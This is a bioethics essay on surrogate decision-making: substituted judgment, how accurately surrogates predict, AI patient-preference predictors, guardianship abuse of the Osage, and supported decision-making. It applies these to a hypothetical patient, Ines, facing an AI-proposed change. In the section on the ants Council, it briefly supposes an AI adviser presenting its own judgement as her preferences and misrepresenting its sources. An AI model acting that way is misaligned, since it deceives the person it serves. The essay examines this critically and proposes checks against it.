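Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave a well-known version of the substituted judgment test in *Deciding for Others* (1989). The surrogate should ask what the patient would decide "if the patient miraculously were to awaken for a few moments" (quoted by Howard and colleagues).

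Buchanan and Brock thought that an advance directive deserves less weight than a decision a competent patient makes at the time of treatment. New treatments may have appeared since the patient signed it, her interests may have changed, and perhaps nobody questioned a rash choice when she made it. They also considered the more radical objection that if brain damage has changed a patient so much that she is no longer the person who signed, the directive seems to bind someone else. They replied that people can lose a great deal of mental capacity and remain the same person, so the objection applies only to the most severe cases, if any.

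Later critics want to change substituted judgment or drop it. Some would have the surrogate describe the patient's values and let the doctors recommend a treatment. Others would let surrogates give more weight to their own preferences. Howard and colleagues answer that most patients want their loved ones to decide for them, and that doctors predict patients' choices even less well than relatives do. This reply supports keeping families involved, but it doesn't show that they can tell what the patient would have chosen. If they usually get that wrong, substituted judgment does little for the patient's autonomy.

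### How well surrogates predict

Researchers can't ask a comatose patient whether a surrogate has predicted her wishes correctly, so they ask competent people what they would want in a hypothetical scenario and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 such studies. In one scenario, a stroke has left you in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks you are unlikely to wake. The question is whether you would want anyone to try to revive you if your heart stopped.

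The studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates correctly predicted what the patient would choose about 68% of the time. Accuracy was no higher among surrogates chosen by the patient than among those assigned by law, and no higher among those who had discussed treatment with the patient.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), a more recent review, found similar accuracy in dementia care, with agreement ranging from 33% to 100% across studies and a median of 71%. Its evidence on whether earlier conversations improve accuracy is more mixed. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, detailed talks about end-of-life care were associated with 89% higher odds of a correct prediction. In a study of 2,750 pairs ten years later, such talks made surrogates less likely to be unsure but no less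 likely to be wrong.

Raw percentages can also flatter surrogates. In one scenario from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would accept a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and their surrogates tried to predict the answer:

| | Patient would accept | Patient would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicted acceptance | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicted refusal | 4 | 1 |

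The surrogates were right in 192 cases, or 96%. But a stranger who predicted that everyone would accept would have been right in 195. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here 97.5% of patients accepted and surrogates predicted acceptance 97.5% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. Kappa is then about 0.18, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly everyone gives the same answer. But patients were much more divided about joining an unfamiliar type of clinical trial, and there surrogates did no better than chance (kappa = −0.02).

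Surrogates' decisions can differ from what the patient would want for several reasons. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believe they should follow their partner's wishes but cannot entirely put their own aside. Some surrogates do not aim to follow the patient's preferences. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being.

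About 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways, according to a review described in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. Even a surrogate who remembered every earlier conversation perfectly would therefore make mistakes, so it would be unfair to compare the 68% figure with 100%.

One small experiment in Clayton and colleagues' review is especially relevant to Ines. Some surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia, while others heard only a verbal description. All those who saw the video predicted correctly, compared with 33% of the others. With only 14 pairs, the size of the difference is unreliable, but it makes sense that people predict better when they can picture the condition. No video could help them picture a change that fits no human concept.

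Deciding for a patient is also hard on families. Howard and colleagues cite research in which a third of surrogates for intensive care patients developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who had made end-of-life decisions.

### Predicting preferences from data

These results led some bioethicists to ask whether a computer could predict better. A patient preference predictor would use the choices of similar people to estimate how likely a patient was to want a treatment. A doctor would enter the patient's condition and characteristics, such as age, education and religion. To build the predictor, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed large surveys that would also ask about people's attitudes, values and experiences, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*.

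Shalowitz and colleagues had tried a very crude version in 2007, based on what most Americans want and using no information about the individual patient. It predicted that anyone would want life-saving treatment if it gave at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases. Surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases, which were probably easier than those in the full review.

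Critics objected that such a predictor uses the wrong kind of evidence. Even if most women of a patient's age and background would refuse a feeding tube, that is not her reason for refusing one. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a personalized predictor, or P4. The paper begins with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

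To build a P4 for S, developers would collect her emails, blog posts, medical records and any answers she had given to questions about treatment, ideally with her advance permission. They would then fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further, so that its output reflects S's writing. They could train it more often on medical records than on less relevant material such as her shopping history. Doctors and relatives could then ask it which treatment S would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strong and certain her preferences were.

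The tests so far are encouraging but limited. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models that predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The models were trained on survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants and repeatedly tested on people left out of the training data. One used only demographic data, another added information usually found in health records, and the third included more about individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, with accuracy reaching 70.6%. None was a language model trained on a person's writing.

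In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues noted that two critics of their proposal, Starke and Jox, had helped develop models that predict patient preferences. Earp and colleagues had not yet finished or formally tested a detailed prototype of their own.

A team at the National University of Singapore has built an early P4 prototype that learns from a person's answers to medical scenarios. According to the university's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, participants agreed with the system 86.7% of the time. It isn't clear that they had recorded their own choices before seeing the system's suggestions. If they hadn't, some may have gone along with those suggestions, so the figure is hard to compare with surrogates' 68%.

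*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* tested whether GPT-4, a 2023 language model, could predict patients' choices between donor kidneys. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient and 78.2% after seeing three. But all 605 patients were simulated with a statistical model, and real people may be less consistent.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to act as their proxy in medical decisions. Over five rounds, nine revised at least one preference. One participant sharply lowered the amount of pain and cost they would accept after thinking through a scenario about resuscitation. People seem to form some of these preferences only when they face the question, so a model trained on their old emails would miss them.

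### Marchegiani's dilemma

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) aims to predict what the patient would have chosen and to base that prediction on evidence about that patient rather than on population statistics. It can meet both goals only if the patient's digital records contain relevant evidence. If they do, the P4 is unnecessary because the family could read that evidence directly. If they don't, it is unhelpful because the model will fill the gap with patterns from its general training and still give an answer.

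Marchegiani imagines Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and will be completely paralysed if she survives on life support. Suppose she had told a close friend, in a long online chat a month earlier, that she could imagine nothing worse than complete paralysis. The P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from reading the chat, including when she said it and how seriously. If Alice had never written about anything similar, the P4 might predict that she would want to live, and her family could not tell that the answer was little more than a guess. The answer could be especially misleading if it imitated her way of writing.

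In the most realistic case, the evidence is mixed. Alice belonged for years to a church that condemns withdrawing life support, and she often repeated its teaching. Recently she confided her doubts to a friend but hid them from her family. A P4 would probably give the older view because it appears more often in the data.

Marchegiani instead proposes a retriever that would search the patient's records and quote relevant statements on both sides of the question, with their dates and sources. The family and doctors would decide what the statements meant. This would expose more private information, including other people's, and would leave relatives with a harder task than a single answer would.

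The dilemma leaves out evidence that is informative only in bulk. Suppose Alice never stated her view of paralysis in any message, but hundreds of small decisions show that she nearly always gave up comfort for independence. A retriever might return a few of these decisions without revealing the pattern, while a predictor might detect it, and the pattern would be hers, not the population's. Marchegiani requires individual evidence to express the patient's beliefs or commitments directly, which seems too strict, since people often show what they value by what they repeatedly do. Her argument about transparency is stronger, because nobody can yet reliably tell whether a fine-tuned model's answer comes from such a pattern or from its general training.

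Earp and colleagues published their defence a month before Marchegiani's paper, in reply to earlier critics. They say experiments are needed to find out how accurate a P4 would be. They cite a study in which a language model with access to interviews predicted people's answers with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani replies that this model had the interview in its prompt, whereas a P4 would have to learn from years of messages through fine-tuning, which would probably work less well.

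Their better argument is that nobody can validate a prediction about an unconscious patient, whether it comes from a model or her husband. She may have left no record of her view, nobody can ask her, and she may die. If she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants or even, on some views, who she is. It would therefore be unfair to hold a P4 to a standard of proof that no relative could meet. They propose comparing the available methods on hypothetical scenarios and using whichever does best.

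This defends the P4's accuracy but not its respect for autonomy. Another critic, Annoni, argues that a correct prediction isn't enough, because autonomy requires the patient to have expressed the preference through an act of self-determination. Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 draws on the patient's own recorded words and behaviour. But if her own words are what matter, Marchegiani can fairly say that showing them to the family respects her more than using them to make a prediction.

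### What surrogates want

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else, 20 of whom had known the patient for at least 20 years. Twenty-one said they would support using a population predictor if it improved accuracy. One described it as a road map to start from, and another said it might be reassuring to know she was not alone. Of the five who were unconvinced, two thought surrogates should choose what is medically best, and one worried that algorithms can discriminate.

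Twenty-four of the 26 said that the surrogate should decide whether to use the predictor. Patients may see this differently. Refolo and colleagues describe a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% said they would want a predictor to play a part if they lost capacity. Other research suggests that most patients care more about getting the treatment they would have chosen than about sparing their families stress. Howard and colleagues suggest a compromise in which doctors follow the prediction unless the surrogate objects. Their sample was small and not random, but the disagreement is plausible because surrogates have to live with the decision.

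Ines can settle this question herself by telling her adviser whether she wants a prediction and how much it should count.

### Asking what Ines would choose

None of the three standards gives anyone authority over Ines, because she has capacity. Her adviser could still use them to decide what to recommend. Any limits she set for it beforehand would work much like an advance directive, but they would cover only effects she can describe.

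In the remaining cases, the adviser could try substituted judgment, which means asking what Ines would choose if she understood everything and recommending that. This works well for milder comprehension gaps. If Ines spent four years studying immunology, she would understand far more about how the treatment works, and she would still recognisably be Ines. Many people have taken such courses without changing what they want from life, so the adviser could make a reasonable guess about what she would decide afterwards.

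Buchanan and Brock imagine a patient who miraculously wakes for a few moments and regains an ability she had lost. The further change would have to give Ines a concept that no human has ever had. Learning it might require a different mind, and a person with a different mind might want different things.

Substituted judgment respects patients by relying on values they actually held. If understanding the further change would give Ines new values, the adviser would be basing its recommendation on values she has never held. This problem remains even if she would still be the same person, which may well be true, since people survive enormous changes in understanding, as Ines did when she learned to read.

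There might not be a single answer to predict. Suppose the adviser simulates a hundred ways of extending Ines's mind until she understands the change. Sixty of the resulting people accept the treatment and forty refuse. Telling Ines that she would probably accept would be misleading. When a daughter is 60% sure that her mother would refuse dialysis, there is usually a fact about what her mother would choose. But the hundred extended versions of Ines might disagree simply because her mind can be extended in different ways.

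The adviser could do better by asking what someone who understood the change would advise the present Ines to do, judging by her present values. The answer might be one she could use, such as that the change would be no worse for her than losing two healthy years. But if nothing she cares about bears on some part of the change, even a perfect adviser has nothing to tell her about how she would value that part.

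Preference predictors do not solve this problem. A population predictor would need other people's informed preferences about the further change, and nobody has any. A P4 trained on Ines's emails would face both sides of Marchegiani's dilemma. People can ask Ines herself where she has a view, and where she has none, the model's answer would be a guess presented as her view. Researchers also could not test it the way Earp and colleagues propose, because they could not describe the scenario to the people whose answers they needed. A retriever might help Ines a little by reminding her which changes in herself she had said she feared.

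### The Council

Conitzer explores the same difficulty in one of his memoirs about humans who serve ants. The narrator is a junior engineer who builds spaceships for ants. The Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, despite disagreement among its members, that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop. The Council gave up asking the ants long ago, and now interprets their behaviour and the little they can communicate. The engineer may submit his own theories but has no time to read all the existing ones.

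The Council is doing substituted judgment for ants, which could never understand the options. Conitzer doubts that it is meaningful to ask what the ants would choose if they understood, because to comprehend such possibilities "the ants would have to be different from what they are." He suggests that the Council might end up simply maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, in which case it would be acting mainly on its own view of what is good for them.

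This is a shift from substituted judgment to best interests, and it would be easy to miss because the Council could keep calling its conclusions the ants' preferences long after the ants' wishes had stopped affecting what it concluded. An AI adviser could do the same to Ines. "You would choose this if you understood" sounds more respectful than "I think this is good for you", and she could not easily tell which of the two was the basis for a recommendation.

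She could ask the adviser to separate them by citing something she has said or done for each reason, or admitting that it is relying on its own judgement. She could then reject a misreading of her values, which the ants could not do. The adviser might still misrepresent where its judgement came from, but a second adviser could check its citations without having to agree with its conclusion.

### Patients who never had capacity, and children

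Patients who have never had capacity, such as infants and some adults with profound intellectual disabilities, have no earlier decisions or considered values for a surrogate to follow, so surrogates normally decide by the patient's best interests. American courts have sometimes tried substituted judgment anyway. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts asked what Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with a profound intellectual disability and leukaemia, would decide about chemotherapy if he were competent but took his incompetence into account. New York's highest court rejected this kind of reasoning in 1981, in the case of John Storar. It quoted an expert who had compared the question to asking whether it would be winter if it snowed all summer.

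Ines resembles Saikewicz only with regard to the further change, which she cannot conceive of. Her adviser could apply the best-interests standard to that change and use Ines's own values for everything else, including the risk of death and the twenty healthy years. But adults who judge an infant's interests know what pain, hunger and comfort are like. No human knows the equivalent facts about the further change, so only an AI system could judge whether it is in Ines's interests.

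Children are a closer comparison in one respect, because they often lack concepts they will acquire later. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah, a 12-year-old with heart failure who refuses a transplant and wants to go home, although she knows she will probably die within months. They ask whether a P4 for children could help by predicting what she would want when she was older.

They conclude that such a prediction cannot support substituted judgment as it does for adults, because a child has no earlier autonomous self whose values a surrogate could respect. The prediction might still count as evidence about the child's best interests. One danger, which Ines also faces, is that a treatment can create the preferences that later lead the patient to approve of it.

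The analogy is also weaker because Hannah will become an adult if she lives, and the adults around her were once children. Ines will not come to understand the further change through ordinary ageing, and no adviser has ever been in her position and grown out of it.

Courts can sometimes override a child's refusal of life-saving treatment, but Ines's refusal would stand even if an accurate model predicted that she would regret it. Her adviser could tell her about the prediction and let her reconsider. Hannah's story comes from a real British case from 2008. Hannah Jones later changed her mind and accepted the transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad she had.

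## Guardianship, supported decision-making and assent

A medical surrogate usually decides about one illness, while a guardian can make most of another adult's decisions for decades. No court would appoint a guardian for Ines today. But if failing to follow an AI system's proposals ever came to count as incapacity, courts would already have guardianship available.

### What a ward loses

In the United States, a guardianship case begins when someone, often a relative, tells a court that a person cannot make some or all of her own decisions. If the judge agrees, he appoints a guardian, and the person becomes the guardian's ward. As Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell (2013) explain in *Supported Decision-Making*, a full or "plenary" guardianship removes all of the ward's legal power to decide, while a limited one leaves her some of it. For example, a judge might give a guardian control of a woman's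 investments but let her keep choosing her doctor and her home.

The losses can go far beyond money, and some critics call guardianship a "civil death". In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities lists rights that people have lost along with their legal capacity, including the rights to vote, marry, have and raise children, consent to medical treatment and live at liberty.

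Guardianship is supposed to be a last resort, but Kohn and colleagues found reason to think courts often impose it on little evidence. In a 1994 American study, most guardianship hearings lasted less than 15 minutes. Judges rarely order limited guardianships, even where the law favours them. Families sometimes seek full control only because a hospital or benefits office won't deal with them otherwise.

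Under a limited guardianship, a guardian would decide only about proposals that no human can follow, and Ines would make every other decision herself. But as AI systems advanced, more of the important proposals would be of this kind, so the guardian would control more of her life each year, without any judge having to expand the guardian's powers.

### The Osage guardianships

The Osage Nation kept the rights to the oil under its land in Oklahoma, and each person on the tribal roll had a headright, a share of the royalties. By the 1920s the Osage were the richest people in the world per person, according to the American Bar Association, but many of them could not spend their own money freely.

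The federal government treated Osage adults as incompetent to manage their affairs unless they had a certificate of competency, and it gave ancestry more weight than ability. According to Marketplace's *How government-mandated "guardianship" enabled the Osage murders* (2023), Congress reaffirmed in 1921 that Osages with no white ancestry would remain legally incompetent. County courts in Oklahoma could also declare an Osage incompetent under state law and appoint a guardian.

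The courts appointed local lawyers, businessmen, politicians and ranchers as guardians, who could approve or refuse purchases as small as a tube of toothpaste. David Grann, author of *Killers of the Flower Moon*, mentions a guardian who regarded an Osage adult as a child of six or eight who buys every new toy he sees.

Guardians took their fees from their wards' money, and many found other ways to profit. Grann describes one who bought a car for $250 and sold it to his ward for $1,250. He cites a government estimate that guardians had taken at least $8 million from Osage accounts by 1925. Similar abuses occurred elsewhere in Oklahoma. The federal Commissioner of Indian Affairs complained that county courts handling other tribes' property had appointed guardians without regard to their fitness, allowed them excessive pay and accepted guarantees from people who could not have covered a theft.

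Under the statute quoted in *In re Pitts' Guardianship*, the federal superintendent for the Osage received a copy of every document filed in these cases, could appear in court to protect an Osage landowner and could investigate guardians. These safeguards achieved little in the case of Mary Pryor, whom a county court declared incompetent and placed under the guardianship of Arthur H. Lamb. In December 1921 he reported spending $4,885.97 of her money in seven months. The superintendent did not appear at the hearing, and the court approved the accounts, according to the Supreme Court of Oklahoma's *Wright v. Lamb* (1924).

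Earlier that year Congress had limited the Interior Secretary's payments from restricted Osage funds to $1,000 a quarter, or about $2,300 over seven months. According to the opinion in *Wright v. Lamb*, the limit applied to the Secretary but not to a guardian or the county court that supervised him. Lamb may have spent every dollar honestly, but federal law did not cap what Pryor's guardian could spend, and the official who might have questioned the accounts stayed away.

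The oil money also led to murder, because outsiders could inherit headrights. William Hale organised the killing of several Osage with help from his nephew Ernest Burkhart. The victims included family members of Burkhart's Osage wife, Mollie, according to the National Archives' *Records Pertaining to the Osage Indian Murders, Register of Guardians*. The FBI officially counted 24 murders, but the American Bar Association notes evidence that hundreds may have died. Local police, prosecutors, doctors, jurors and judges were corrupt, so the Osage had few people nearby they could safely complain to.

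Reform came slowly. In the 1920s the federal government brought at least 20 lawsuits against guardians on behalf of Osage wards and settled them without trial, according to NASGA (2022), a campaign group against guardianship abuse. In 1925 Congress required the Interior Secretary's approval before a court could appoint a guardian for an Osage who had no certificate of competency or had at least half Indian ancestry. Congress did not stop non-Osages from inheriting more than a lifetime interest in a headright until 1978, according to Osage Culture. YES! Magazine reports that Native Americans never recovered the land and money they had lost through guardianships. The federal government was an imperfect protector too, and in 2011 it agreed to pay the Osage Nation $380 million to settle claims that it had mismanaged the tribe's trust funds.

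The Osage could understand money as well as their neighbours could, and calling them "incompetent" mainly benefited people who wanted to control their money. A company that owned a very capable AI system would have a similar reason to call everyone else incompetent, and the claim would be more plausible. Ines therefore has good reason to insist that nobody who stands to gain from the treatment may decide whether she is fit to choose, or pick the intermediary who helps her.

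### What courts know about guardians today

American courts are supposed to supervise guardians, mainly by reviewing their reports and accounts. Kohn and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.5 million adults under guardianship, but the plausible range runs from one to three million because many states keep poor records. In one survey, nearly two-thirds of the state court offices that replied had no separate figures on guardianship cases.

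Nobody knows how common abuse by guardians is. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office identified hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and exploitation by guardians, and in 2016 it reported that the extent of such abuse was still unknown. The limited evidence also suggests that most guardianships are still full ones. Researchers who interviewed 13 wards of public guardians found that only four contributed to decisions about their daily activities. The sample is tiny, but courts rarely measure whether wards take part in decisions, and a guardian can file perfect accounts every year without ever asking the ward what she wants.

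### Article 12 and the case for abolition

Many disability rights advocates want to replace guardianship rather than supervise it better. They rely on Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, which recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The UN committee that monitors the treaty interpreted the article in a 2014 general comment.

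The Committee distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and exercise them, for instance by signing a lease or refusing an operation. Mental capacity is decision-making skill, which varies between people and situations. The Committee holds that everyone has legal capacity because they are human, and that a lack of mental capacity never justifies taking it away.

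States have taken away people's legal capacity on three kinds of grounds: a diagnosis, a decision with bad consequences, or a failed test of whether the person can understand and weigh the relevant information. The Committee rejects all three, including the test of understanding, which many people who oppose relying on a diagnosis alone would accept. It argues that officials apply such tests mainly to disabled people, presume to measure the inner workings of a mind, and then deny a basic right to anyone who fails.

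A state must therefore abolish substitute decision-making and offer support instead. Offering support while keeping guardianship is not enough. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the decision should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" and not her best interests. Suppose a man who doesn't speak must either move to a care home or live with his brother. Under the best interests standard, officials ask which home would be better for him. Under the Committee's standard, they ask what he seems to want, and might give great weight to how he relaxes when his brother arrives and pushes strangers away.

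This supports Ines's claim to make the decision herself. If legal capacity doesn't depend on passing a test of understanding, her failure to understand the further change cannot transfer her authority to a machine or a committee. However, the "best interpretation" standard is less helpful to her adviser, because her behaviour provides no evidence about the further change, whereas the man's behaviour is evidence about living with his brother.

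### Objections from states and scholars

Several governments have resisted the Committee's view. When Canada and Australia ratified the treaty, they declared that they understood it to permit substitute decisions in some circumstances, with safeguards. Kohn and colleagues point out that even countries that reformers treat as models keep some form of guardianship as a safety net. Amita Dhanda, who supports the Committee's reading, concedes that the text of Article 12 does not prohibit substitute decisions, and relies instead on its negotiating history. The Committee has not softened its position, and in 2025 it told North Korea to abolish guardianship and every other form of substituted decision-making, according to the International Disability Alliance (2025).

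The hardest cases for abolition are people who cannot express any will. A man in a coma cannot choose between two operations, so someone else must. Calling the choice an interpretation may change which evidence that person consults, but she is still choosing for him. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, notes that the Committee has given little guidance on what its standard requires. A relative could therefore present her own opinion as an interpretation, as surrogates can with substituted judgment. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* repeats a related warning from Buchanan and Brock, that evidence of what someone prefers has less moral weight than that person's deliberate choice.

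Largent (2020) treats supported and surrogate decisions as complementary, which fits patients whose condition changes. Someone recovering from a brain injury might need a surrogate in the first week, a lot of support in the second month and no support after a year. Largent's position is also more convincing than the Committee's for unconscious patients. The Committee has a better case when officials ignore a person's clear wishes because she failed a test.

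Advocates of abolition also argue that surrogate decisions are an indefensible form of paternalism. *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect* (Barclay, 2024) examines this argument. The argument assumes that support is free of paternalism, but whether it is depends on what the supporter does. A sister who tells her brother only about the flats she approves of has made most of the decision for him, even though he makes the final choice.

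### How supported decision-making works

In supported decision-making, the person makes her own decisions, and others help her reach and express them. A supporter might explain a tenancy agreement in simple words, go with her to the bank, or work out what a gesture means. Some people rely on a circle of support, a group of relatives and friends who meet with them regularly.

The laws that reformers cite as models give supporters more power than this description suggests. In British Columbia, an adult can sign a Representation Agreement even if she could not make an ordinary contract. She keeps her legal capacity and can revoke the agreement at any time. Her representative must consult her and follow her wishes, but only as far as is reasonable. In Saskatchewan, a court can appoint a co-decision-maker, who must accept the adult's decision if a reasonable person could have made it and it is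 unlikely to lose her money. In Sweden, a *god man*, or mentor, is supposed to act with the person's consent, but the authorities can appoint one without it.

Kohn and colleagues worry that supporters may exert undue influence. Some will do so deliberately, and support often takes place in private with little accountability. Others will steer the person without noticing, by how they frame the question, by misjudging what the person wants, or simply by their manner of talking. Banks and doctors may add to the problem by treating the supporter as the one in charge. The person may also defer to the supporter out of trust, so that the supporter in effect makes a decision that is formally the person's own.

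Kohn (2021) later argued that American laws on supported decision-making can undermine the independence they are meant to promote and make exploitation easier. Whitlatch and Diller (2022) discuss difficulties for older people, who may have fewer friends just as they need more support. If only one relative is left to help, nobody else may notice when she starts giving instructions instead of advice.

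Research has not settled how often these things happen. The studies that Kohn and colleagues found tell more about who uses support than about whether it works:

- In Saskatchewan, 30 of 446 applications over about seven years asked for a co-decision-maker. More than 90% asked for a guardian.
- In British Columbia, a registry recorded 989 standard Representation Agreements in three and a half years. Close to 90% named a relative.
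- In a master's thesis on 93 people with a more powerful kind of agreement in British Columbia, over 80% spoke to their representative at least several times a week. About half had discussed health care only in general terms.

Frequent contact is encouraging, since a representative who talks to someone every day has more chances to learn what she values. But the thesis does not cover how any particular decision was made, so it cannot show whose wishes prevailed. Kohn and colleagues found no research on the quality of decisions made with support, and hardly any on how support affects the people who receive it.

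Newer work is more hopeful but does not fill that gap. *Supported Decision-making as an Alternative to Guardianship* (Trends in State Courts, 2023) links a sense of control to better health and greater resistance to abuse, and suggests that support can delay more restrictive measures for people with dementia. Constanzo, Glen and Krieger, whose organisations have run large American programmes, still say there is little evidence of how support works in practice.

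Support helps most when someone can follow a simplified explanation. A supporter could show Ines the treatment's death rate as a picture and help her organise her questions about pain or family. But she could only defer to her supporter on the further change, which is the outcome Kohn and colleagues fear.

### A prosthesis for thinking

The philosophers Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers see such dependence as compatible with a person's own agency. They note that everyone thinks with outside help, such as notebooks, reminders and conversations with friends. They suggest that a trustee could do part of a disabled person's thinking as an artificial leg does part of someone's walking, replacing a missing function while the person is still the one who walks.

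Suppose a woman with a severe intellectual disability cannot put into words what a good life would be for her. Her trustee notices that she is calm near water, dislikes crowds and lights up when she can feed animals, and he uses these reactions to form a plan for her to live on a small farm. Silvers and Francis want such a plan to be authentic, which means that she must be the sole inspiration for it and the trustee must keep his own personality out of it.

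Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, object that the trustee still does the thinking, just as a tailor still makes the suit however closely it fits the wearer. Moving someone's arm in a way that she enjoys doesn't help her to move it unless she directs, authorises or contributes to the movement. Their objection covers only people who lack self-consciousness and cannot reason about what to do, and they accept that people with milder disabilities may well make assisted decisions. They also think the problem would be much less acute if someone had left instructions before losing her abilities.

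Ines can direct and authorise what her adviser does, so she is much closer to the user of an artificial leg than to the wearer of a suit. She can set its goals, correct its account of her values and reject its conclusion. The objection still applies to one step, the judgement that "this change would cost you no more than two healthy years". Wasserman and McMahan mention facilitated communication, in which a helper helps a disabled person type. People who disagree about the method agree that the disabled person cannot be the author of a message containing information she could not have known. By that test, the judgement is the adviser's. Ines can adopt it as a reason for her decision, as patients adopt a surgeon's estimate, but she has not thought it through with an artificial aid.

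McCarthy and Howard, in *Supported Decision-Making*, think a prosthesis is the wrong model for a supporter. People often want a supporter with opinions and a stake in their lives, because that is why they trust her. They compare a good trustee to an octopus's arm, which explores with some independence while the animal's brain keeps overall authority. In their view, a trustee may contribute ideas of her own as long as she does not dominate the patient, meaning that she has no power to commit the patient to something unconnected to the patient's own outlook.

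They set five conditions. The trustee must be able to justify the decision publicly in terms of what the patient cares about. The patient must have a chance to contest both the decision and the trustee's role, and it must not be reasonable to interpret her behaviour as an objection. She must also get regular opportunities to reaffirm the trustee, and she may refuse a particular trustee without giving a reason. Doctors, social workers and advocates watch the process and challenge the trustee's account if it doesn't match what the patient has shown.

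Most of these conditions suit Ines well. She could dismiss her adviser at will and make it defend each recommendation in front of her doctor. The public justification would be incomplete, however, because her doctor could check whether the adviser had described her values correctly, but not whether the further change would respect them. Regular chances to replace the adviser would also come too late once she had taken a permanent treatment.

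### Permission, assent and limits on risk

Some people cannot give valid consent even with excellent support, but their wishes still matter. Ethicists call such a person's agreement assent and her objection dissent. McCarthy and Howard criticise a 2007 ruling by a federal appeals court in Washington, *Doe ex rel. Tarlow v. District of Columbia*. The court held that decisions about surgery for people who had never had legal capacity should rest on a good-faith view of their best interests, not on their known wishes. The plaintiffs had expressed clear wishes about the operations, but the court did not treat their assent or dissent as decisive.

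Under American rules for research with children, a parent gives permission and the child, if old enough, gives assent. An independent review board must approve the study first, and the risk it can accept depends on whether the study may benefit the child.

| Study | When the board may approve it | Parental permission |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | The risks are no greater than those of daily life or routine examinations | One parent can be enough |
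| Higher risk, with possible direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk and compares at least as well as the alternatives | One parent can be enough |
| Higher risk, with no direct benefit | The risk is only slightly above minimal, the procedures resemble what the child already experiences, and the study should yield vital knowledge about the child's condition | Both parents, where possible |
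| Anything else | The federal health secretary consults experts, invites public comment and finds that the study addresses a serious problem affecting children | Both parents, where possible |

Assent means active agreement, so a child who merely fails to object has not given it. If a study offers an important health benefit that is available nowhere else, however, the board can let it go ahead without her assent. Even willing parents cannot enrol a healthy child in a dangerous study that would not benefit her, unless the study passes the special federal review.

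Children who are wards of the state must also have an advocate, besides the guardian, in the riskier studies that offer them no direct benefit. The advocate must have no connection with the research or with the guardian's organisation. This gives the child someone to check the guardian, a protection Mary Pryor lacked when the superintendent did not appear.

England and Wales have a similar role for some adults, the independent mental capacity advocate. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, professionals must take all practicable steps to help someone decide before they conclude that she can't, and an unwise choice does not prove incapacity. If she lacks capacity for a decision, they decide in her best interests, taking account of her past and present wishes. If she also has no relative or friend whom they can consult, the authorities must normally bring in an advocate when she faces serious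 medical treatment or a long-term move into a hospital or care home.

The advocate can meet the person in private, read the relevant records and ask for another medical opinion. She reports on what the person would probably want and on the alternatives. The doctor or official must consider her report but need not follow it, and she can challenge the decision. Like the solicitor in the *Etridge* cases, she has no veto, but nobody needs her signature to make a loan binding, so the other side has less reason to want a quick approval.

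In research other than trials of medicines, which have their own rules, the Act gives great weight to a person's objections. Researchers must ask someone who knows the person, or an independent nominee, whether she would want to take part. They may not do anything she appears to object to, even if she only shows signs of resistance, unless it protects her from harm or relieves pain. Someone who doesn't know what a blood test is for can therefore prevent one by pulling her arm away. Researchers must also withdraw a participant who indicates in any way that she wants to stop. If a study cannot benefit her, its risk to her must be negligible.

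### A package for Ines

Ines is an adult with full capacity, so none of these rules applies to her as a person. They could still apply to the one part of the treatment she cannot understand. For example, the proposer might be allowed to make the further change only if an independent intermediary able to follow the proposal gave permission, Ines herself actively agreed, the risk was below a fixed ceiling, and the change could be undone.

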